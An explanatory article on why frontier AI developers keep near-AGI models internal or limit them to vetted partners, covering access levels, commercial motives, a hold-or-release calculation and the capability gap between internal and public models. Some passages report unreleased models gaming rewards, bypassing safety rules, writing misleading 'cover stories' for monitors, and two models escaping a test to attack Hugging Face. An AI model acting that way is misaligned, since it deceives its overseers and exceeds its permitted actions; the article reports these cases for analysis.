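# Near-AGI systems restricted by their developers: effects on power, research and public access

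## What it means to lock down a near-AGI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. They are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. When a frontier developer finishes a model, it has to decide who can use it. It can sell the model as a public service, offer it to a few chosen customers, put the files online for anyone to download, or keep it for its own staff. Keeping a model in-house used to look like a stage before a product launch, but that has changed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources who described a debate inside both companies about whether to reserve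 future frontier models for internal use only.

A near-AGI system is one that matches or approaches skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. The definition includes AI research because a system that can do it can help build its own successor. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar for AGI itself. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) breaks the charter's definition into three conditions: the system covers a wide range of economically valuable work, does it better than humans, and does it with a high degree of autonomy. Others define AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, and that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. There is no accepted test for AGI, but the term "near-AGI" avoids the dispute, since the advantage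 a company gets from keeping a system to itself depends on what work the system can do, whether or not it counts as AGI.

By this standard, the systems of late 2026 are close to AGI, but unevenly so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, who also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The scores in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) vary widely: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that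 an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. On AI research, the best public evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mainly because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI.

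### Degrees of access

A developer can let outsiders use a model, inspect it (study its inner workings as well as its answers), modify it, or cut off other people's access to it. The table lists five degrees of access, from most to least restricted.

| Degree of access | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer, and outsiders it invites | The developer | The developer |
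| Vetted partners | Approved people and organisations | Partners can test its answers; a closer look needs the developer's agreement | The developer; partners where it permits | The developer, partner by partner, unless partners hold copies |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who accepts the terms, for permitted purposes | Anyone can test its answers; the inner workings stay private | The developer; users only through tools it offers | The developer, for one account or for everyone |
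| Public service with few limits | Anyone, for almost any purpose | As above, with fewer refusals in the way | As above | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Anyone | Anyone, including to remove safeguards | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

The top row is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Access can be uneven even within the company, which may tell only a small group of employees that a system exists. A company can also sell a model to the public while keeping a less restrained version for internal use. For example, developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are not for sale.

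Vetted access is limited to people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved. It matters a great deal whether the partner gets a login or a copy of the model, because the developer can cancel a login but cannot reliably police a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) observes that the developer has no full view of who is passing files to whom. In 2022, for example, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after hosting began.

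The two kinds of public service differ in their safeguards, which are the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came with many rules on its use. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden, and subject to review, so a chatbot confined to mathematics would probably pass and an open-ended one would not. A service with few limits drops most such rules, but the model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can restore the rules or shut the service down.

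Weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. An online service lets people use the tool, within limits the developer sets, without giving them the information. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, pass it on to others, and keep using it even if the developer later regrets the release. Releasing a model with a part held back works poorly as a safeguard. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the text was often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

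Access widens unevenly down the table. From the first row to the fourth, the number of possible users grows from a company's staff to the general public, but only the developer has access to the inner workings. Outsiders could also study a model that none of them can use. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher might send the developer a tool for analysing the model, which the developer would run before returning the results. "Anyone" in the bottom row is an overstatement, because consumer hardware cannot run the largest models. OpenAI (2020) gave this as a reason for selling GPT-3 as a service, arguing that only larger companies could have afforded to run the model themselves.

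### Three meanings of "locked down"

People who call a system locked down may be complaining that they cannot use it, that the company hides what it has, or that a private firm owns it. These three conditions often occur together and are easy to confuse.

A developer can restrict the use of a system without keeping it secret. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone could learn that the model existed and see some of what it could do, but hardly anyone could use it. An earlier Anthropic model was both restricted and secret. The company had it in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, and an employee later described it as being as capable as ChatGPT. The public heard about it from a journalist in 2023.

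A developer can also keep details of a model secret while many people use it. Solaiman recounts that OpenAI let early customers send requests to GPT-3 without telling them the sizes of the models they were using. Outsiders worked out the sizes by running standard tests through the service.

OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products while continuing to offer it to other customers (OpenAI, 2020). Outside developers kept building with the technology, even though the two companies had rights in it that nobody else had. A model's owner also need not be the one who decides about access. Shevlane proposes that a government or an independent body could set the rules for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

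The distinction between secrecy and restricted access matters for proposed remedies. A law that made companies disclose their internal models would end the secrecy, but outsiders would still be unable to use the models.

### From staged release to internal use

The practice of withholding language models for safety reasons is usually traced to GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the decision to withhold it over concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results anyway. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time with pauses to study their effects, and shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security.

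By November OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model. In a study by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the model's text an average credibility rating of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding the full model had little benefit. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. That is thin evidence for an irreversible release, though GPT-2 was weak enough that the stakes were low.

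OpenAI restricted GPT-3 differently. It kept the weights and in June 2020 began selling access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. At first only approved customers could join, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before it went live. OpenAI's first stated reason for not publishing the weights was that sales would pay for research. It also cited the cost of running such large models and its ability to cut off API users who caused harm. A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI started with what it called a very limited number of them.

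Two years later, Shevlane set out the theory and called it structured access. The developer needs controls on use, which determine who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from getting round the first set by altering or rebuilding it. GPT-3 was an early example, but GPT-2 was not, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could change it at will. Solaiman then sorted the options into a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to stay closed.

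These schemes mostly describe a developer gradually widening access. OpenAI spoke in 2020 of broadening access over time, and it launched GPT-4 publicly after holding it internally for six months. By 2025 Stix and colleagues were predicting that companies would use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service, though they acknowledged having little public evidence. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months, even as the company launched GPT-5. In 2026 vetted access became a way to handle the strongest models, most visibly in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations a model that finds software flaws.

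The reasons for restricting models have also changed. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Mills's sources say the newest models have been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, which is a worry about the models themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some of the people Mills spoke to favour an arrangement not listed in the table, in which the models stay inside the companies and the public gets products made with them, for instance in science or mathematics.

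### Power, and who could check it

Power concentration is a shift of control to a small group that others can no longer check. It is economic when the group controls what other people can make, sell or earn, and rivals, customers and regulators can no longer resist. It is political when the group controls decisions that bind everyone else, such as laws, elections or the use of force, and voters, courts and legislatures can no longer resist. A company may get very rich from a private model without concentrating power in this sense, as long as competitors can undercut it and a court can still rule against it.

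Solaiman calls avoiding concentrated power one of the most prominent arguments for giving outsiders access. Few organisations can build such systems, and those few also shape how the systems behave and where the field goes next. The argument is a good one, but opening a model does not necessarily spread power. Shevlane, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, distinguishes the freedom to use a downloaded model as one likes from the power that the developer of a hosted model has over how others use it. Publishing the weights removes the developer's power but does not give it to users, who still have no say over what other users do. Making a tool available to everyone also does not always help the weak most. Shevlane's example is handcuffs, which help the police however many are on sale, because the police have the legal right to make arrests. Restriction can even work against the powerful,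 if a developer refuses its system to a government that wants it for repression.

The question is when restricting a system shifts power, to whom, and whether the shift can be reversed. Power could move to the executives who decide on access, the partners they approve, or a government with a say in the approvals. The table seems to favour restriction on reversibility, because a developer can widen access at any time but cannot recall weights it has published. However, this comparison covers only access to the model. A late release gives the public the old model but doesn't undo what the company did while nobody else had a comparable system, and the company keeps whatever the model helped it build.

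## Why a developer would keep its best system to itself

A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales after paying to train it. It may do so because it fears what customers would do with the model, or because it has a use for the model that is worth more than the sales. The two cases look alike from outside but have different consequences for who gains power.

### Reasons to hold a model back

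In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing, only to invited companies, citing the risk of misuse. It wanted them to patch their systems before criminals could use the model to find the flaws. The company planned to curb the model's hacking ability before any public release, according to The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026). A week later OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities, for vetted users only. Fear of misuse is normally a reason to delay release while companies patch the flaws and the developer finishes its safeguards. It is a reason to keep a model in-house indefinitely only if no safeguard is good enough. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) describes people who think none is. They expect a determined user to keep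 trying new prompts until the model helps with a bioweapon, and they don't trust the monitoring to catch it.

A model that outsiders cannot query is also harder to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns by three Chinese companies to distil its models, which means training their own models on its outputs. The Economist thought that denying copiers access would work better than intellectual-property law. Stix and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that a company that expects the first AGI to win the whole market has reason to deny its rivals even ordinary customer access. But keeping a model in-house does little to prevent theft, because a foreign state that breaks into the company's network can take the weights whether or not the model is on sale.

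Preparing a release also takes work, which Patel calls "schlep". The company has to build classifiers to catch dangerous requests, design user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and involve its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as making slide decks and animated videos. AI companies have always had to do this work, but they give up more by doing it once the same engineers could be using the model to speed up research.

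Serving customers also takes chips. Anthropic priced Mythos at five times the rate for Opus 4.6, then its most powerful public model, and had recently begun limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) recounts that sceptics wondered whether the real reason for the restriction was that the company could not handle the demand. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. However, *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes leaked text in which the company called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Cost therefore affected the timing, whatever the original reason for the restriction. OpenAI has been short of chips too. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive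 said the company had "badly undershot" and had shut down its video business, Sora, to free computing power for coding. Altman thought Sora would have been very successful, so OpenAI has shown that it will give up a promising product when it lacks chips.

Companies may also fear the reaction to a release. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model put another group of people out of work, companies might expect the government to step in, and might prefer to use their models where nobody would notice. The US government has already intervened for other reasons. According to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to a federal request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers, and Anthropic had recently pulled its public model Fable in response to the government. But withholding a model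 can also provoke a reaction once people find out. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) collected responses to Mills's report on unreleased models. The former White House adviser Neera Tanden wrote, "You should not release a technology no one can control". Representative Greg Casar called for oversight of the companies and said Americans should hear from their employees directly. A progressive news outlet complained that the companies were still getting "all the power and money".

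Finally, the model may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that runs a model able to do their work, and so goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They suggest that income from licences might "quickly pale in comparison". People disagree about how soon this could happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months.

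A developer can also use the model in its own products. In July 2026 Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that the right strategy depends on the size of a company's lead. A company far ahead should sell access at a high markup. If several companies are level, the profit is in products built on the models. The essay suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were narrowly ahead, might do best to keep their strongest models and build products that competitors could not match with older ones. The Economist had described a milder form of this in April. Cursor, a coding application, lets business customers switch between models from different companies, but it cannot easily support a model that its engineers cannot access. Customers who want that model may turn to the developer's own coding tool.

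### Reasons to release

Developers have a financial reason to release their best models quickly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that companies earn back a significant part of the enormous cost of training in the few months after a model's release. After that, competitors have caught up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable period. Ball was objecting to delays imposed by the government, but the same reasoning applies when a company chooses to delay a model.

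OpenAI's sales that summer lend this some support. The company made GPT-5.6 generally available in July. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had risen 35% since the start of the quarter to over $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures collected by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. That is an increase of roughly $10 billion a year. If GPT-5.6 had caused all of it, a week's delay would have cost OpenAI about $200 million. This estimate is probably too high, since other products must have contributed.

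Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, but little of this seems to have come from Fable 5, its best public model. Willison cites an index based on billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. Fable 5 accounted for 8% of those companies' spending on Anthropic models in July, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. The index attributed only 63% of the spending to specific models, so Fable 5's share of that portion was about 13%. The temporary shutdown may have reduced its sales, and Ramp's customers are not representative of businesses worldwide. Still, if most customers buy the second-best model, a company can withhold the best one without losing much revenue, as long as it has something good to sell in the meantime.

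Competition makes withholding a model riskier, because customers can go elsewhere and a private advantage may not last. Big Technology thought there might be five to seven leading companies, counting Chinese developers of open-weight models and firms such as Google and Meta that can afford to put profit second. Lee saw Anthropic's shortage of capacity as an opening for OpenAI. But competition also lowers what a company can earn by selling access to a model, which is why Big Technology expected companies to turn to products.

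Investors generally want sales. Anthropic, which has since gone public, told them in the summer that it had 6,000 customers each spending at least $100,000 a year. Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody spends $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved firms. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's planned site in Ohio could cost more than $500 billion, and Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of it. Some investors may be willing to wait, however. Stix and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to make one product, a safe superintelligence, and apparently to sell nothing before it.

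Companies also have stated missions, which do not always favour release. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. That is a reason to build a model, but only indirectly a reason to sell it to everyone. In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also disclosed a training delay in that essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice than withholding a finished model, because the company cannot use the model either.

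### A hold-or-release calculation

Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide whether to keep it in-house for six months. On purely financial grounds, it should hold the model back when

E > R − C − L

Here E is the expected value of exclusive use, R is the revenue the company would give up, C is the cost of preparing and running a public release, and L is the expected cost of the lawsuits, penalties and backlash that release would add.

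Two of these terms are easy to overstate. A company can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, so E covers only what the company gains from being the sole user, mainly a longer lead over rivals who cannot buy or copy the model. R covers only the sales the new model would add to those of the older models still on the market.

The figures in the table are invented. They show how the answer can change with the speed of AI progress.

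| Invented figures for six months | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lead from withholding the model | 1 month | 3 months |
| Value of each month of lead | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| E, value of exclusive use | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| R, revenue forgone | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| C, cost of release | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| L, liability and backlash | $1 billion | $2 billion |
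| R − C − L, net gain from release | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Better choice for the company | Release | Hold |

Revenue is the same in both columns on the assumption that a stronger model earns more each week but goes out of date sooner. The cost of release doubles because engineers and chips have become more valuable in research. Even so, the difference in E determines whether the company releases the model. With the slow column's costs and the fast column's E, the company would still hold the model ($12 billion against $4 billion). With the fast column's costs and the slow column's E, it would still release ($1 billion against $2 billion).

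E is also the hardest term to observe because it depends on what executives believe about how soon AI will automate research and how much a lead will then be worth. Two companies with identical models and sales could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

The calculation leaves out everyone outside the company, including people who would have benefited from the model and people whom its misuse would have harmed. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, although a company can recover part of R with a smaller L by selling to vetted partners at a high price. And keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk of an accident. Earlier in 2026, according to Raw Story, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so that they could cheat. Mills says the models were unreleased. If internal use were more dangerous than release, and the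 company had to pay for the damage, L could be negative.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's report, which the news site Axios published on 24 November, is the fullest public account of how the companies see this choice. Sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.

The report describes two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models get better at cheating for the reward, and may bypass safety rules if that raises their score. The second is that advanced models are harder to monitor. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it answered, but the most advanced internal models show less of that reasoning, and some have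 written a misleading "cover story" for the people watching.

Besides the proposal to keep future models internal, OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited delays it had accepted in the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

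Mills documents a debate, but does not show that either company has adopted a policy of internal use only, or that commercial advantage is behind the proposal. The employees' worry about money was that executives would put profit before safety, presumably by releasing models too readily. The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how senior they are or how many work at each company. The report also gives no test scores for the unreleased models and no measure of how far ahead they are.

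### Will release become less attractive?

Patel instead expects the profit motive to discourage release. In this forecast, the drawbacks of release grow for the leading company, for the reasons already given, while the benefits shrink, because reaching superintelligence first would earn far more in the long run than selling a little more of today's AI. The employees and Patel could both be right, because a company that cares only about profit would release too much while sales matter most and too little once its lead matters more.

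Patel's main evidence is a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that about a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. The blogger AdamYedidia (2026), who quotes the passage in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay persuasive overall. But these are an outside investor's estimates, and they would look much the same at a company that released every model promptly. Training takes a great deal of computing power whether or not the models are released, and Anthropic's staff could be making heavier use of models that are already public. The figures suggest that customers are becoming less central to Anthropic's business, but they do not show that it is withholding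 models for advantage.

Stix and colleagues had made a similar forecast in April 2025, relying more on economic theory. Training a model is a large fixed cost, but answering one more query costs very little, so the leader can serve a huge market and leave the runner-up with little. In such a market, they argued, a company might release nothing until it had a "champion". Their examples of long internal use were weaker than the theory, because neither was a near-AGI system held back to beat rivals. OpenAI kept Voice Engine, a speech system, in-house for more than a year, partly to study its safety, and Meta used a tool for testing code only on its own platforms.

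Contrary to both forecasts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to share the technology. "I want to put that in everyone's hands", he said in a July 2026 interview quoted by Big Technology, adding, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Big Technology conceded that hoarding might be unlikely. In August, Altman warned against leaving control of AI to a handful of companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He returned to the subject in October in Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), where he also discussed the unsolved problem of keeping superhuman models inside a secure test environment.

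Altman's statements are probably sincere, but they are weak evidence about what OpenAI will do. The company currently makes its money by selling access, so it gives up little by making the promise. The promise also has no deadline, and releasing a model to everyone after a two-year delay would technically satisfy it.

### Decisions that would reveal the motive

Release timing is one clue to whether a company is hoarding a model. If it withholds the model for the reason it states, it should release the model soon after that reason goes away. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, which began a restricted preview on 26 June with roughly twenty organisations that the government had approved one by one, according to the blog post *Dario Altman*, and launched generally in July. Anthropic also followed its restricted model, Mythos, with a public counterpart, Fable. Both cases are evidence against hoarding,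 though they date from a period when sales still mattered a great deal to both companies. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on gaps in access, rates models that are never released as a more severe problem than models that are released late. By that standard, the worrying sign would be a delay that kept growing after the company had met its own conditions for release.

Prices and the allocation of computing power are further evidence of why a company restricts a model. A company that is short of chips can charge more, as Anthropic did for Mythos. If it refuses to sell at any price while expanding its own use of the same model, it has chosen to keep its chips for its own use. Outsiders may soon be able to check this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they allocate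 computing power. A falling share for customers would fit Patel's forecast, although a breakdown by model would be much more informative than a total.

How a company uses the model internally also matters. Patel argues that if a company cannot control a model well enough to sell it, using that model to build a more capable one is even more dangerous, and would therefore require the company to release the model publicly first. This objection is strong when the fear is that the model itself will misbehave, but weaker when the fear is misuse, because a company can reasonably trust its own staff with a tool that it would not give to strangers. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to develop a better one. A company that voluntarily adopted such a rule would give up much of the value of exclusive use, which is hard to explain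 if that were its goal. Anthropic's training delay is similar but less clear evidence, because better security also protects the company's property.

Products are harder to interpret because selling software built on a model that the company refuses to license would fit both Big Technology's prediction and the plan that some of Mills's sources favour on safety grounds, in which the public gets products and the company keeps the models inside. The company's choice of partners would distinguish the two. If safety is its only concern, it should give competing software firms access on the same terms as any other firm that meets the security conditions.

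## How far internal systems are ahead, and how their use widens the lead

The internal-external gap is the difference between a developer's best internal system and the best one the public can use. People usually measure it in months, which can mislead if AI progress speeds up. A company that always releases its models three months after finishing them keeps the same gap in time, but each three-month wait then contains more progress, so the public falls further behind in what it can do. Patel expects the gap in capability to grow for this reason, even if companies release their models no later than they do now.

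The lag is the time between a developer first having a capability and the public being able to use an equally good system, from any company. A model that never goes on sale can therefore lose its advantage within weeks if a better one becomes available to the public. A developer's lead over the public is usually larger than its lead over its rivals, because its rivals have unreleased models too.

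### From months to capability

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and the public is L months behind. The internal system is then L/d doublings ahead, which makes it more capable by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
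| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

The formula needs a measure of capability for which doubling makes sense. The usual choice is METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. On this measure, a factor of 1.7 means that when the best public model can manage a four-hour task, the internal one can manage one of nearly seven hours. It doesn't mean that the internal model is 1.7 times as useful.

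METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, January 2026). The latest figure, from the plot METR updated on 20 November, is about four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so the middle column is the best current guess. The two-month column is hypothetical and shows what would happen if progress became much faster. The November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) is based on public models, so its doubling time describes the pace of releases. The internal frontier may be moving at a different speed.

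The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that inflates every horizon equally doesn't affect the gap formula, because it cancels out when one model's horizon is divided by another's. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time would still leave the value of a three-month lag between about 1.6 and 1.8. An error that grows with task difficulty would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and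 had estimated the rest.

A bigger problem is that the tests may not resemble research. Most progress has come on "verifiable" tasks, whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes for their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference in level would cancel out of the formula, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If capability at real research doubles every seven months instead of every four, a three-month lag means a 1.3-fold difference in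 capability instead of a 1.7-fold one.

### Evidence on unreleased models

The most detailed official account of an unreleased model comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a system it called Model 2, along with Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company considered Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, Anthropic's own test, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so Model 2 closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos 5 and a perfect score.

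The difference is real but moderate. We can't convert it into months without knowing how fast CoBench scores normally rise. It may also understate the gap, since Anthropic warned that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was impressed by how much the company voluntarily disclosed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

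Gizchina took Model 2 to be the next flagship, delayed by unfinished testing, but Anthropic told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains without intending to release them. If so, Model 2 is evidence of a gap in capability between internal and public models, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long public release lags behind, because Anthropic didn't intend to release it.

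Release dates give a better idea of the lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and opened it to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company had put Fable on sale by the end of June, so public access followed vetted access by less than three months. The full lag was longer, because Anthropic had the model before April.

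A chart of computing use that OpenAI published for another purpose, in *Research acceleration* (2026), includes training runs on Astra-class models from 20 July, 45 days before GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. OpenAI therefore had the model in some form for at least 45 days before launch, and possibly much longer. Staff may have had a finished version for less time, because most of the Astra runs up to 6 August were tests of safety and security improvements.

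OpenAI delayed Astra's release partly because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The launch closed only part of the gap. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Five days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a still more powerful unreleased model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

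### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known achievement of an unreleased model is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, announced the proof on 20 November 2026, the day after the company's stock market debut. Golden (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that Alpöge posted a four-page explanation and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

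The proof is correct. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that several checking programs accepted it, and that separately written tools confirmed it proves the Riemann hypothesis rather than a weaker statement. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked together on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering the search towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me" and made dozens of contributions that left him in awe.

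Mills identified the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An earlier result gives some idea of how fast such versions were improving. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased research version had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did raise the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. The difference was probably due partly to a stronger model, and partly to Alpöge's guidance and the new ideas that other mathematicians and AI systems had found in the meantime.

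The proof does not show how far behind the public models were. Finding out would require testing a public model with the same hints and computing power. The result did surprise outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still projected a solution in about 2035, although many of its forecasters update their predictions only occasionally.

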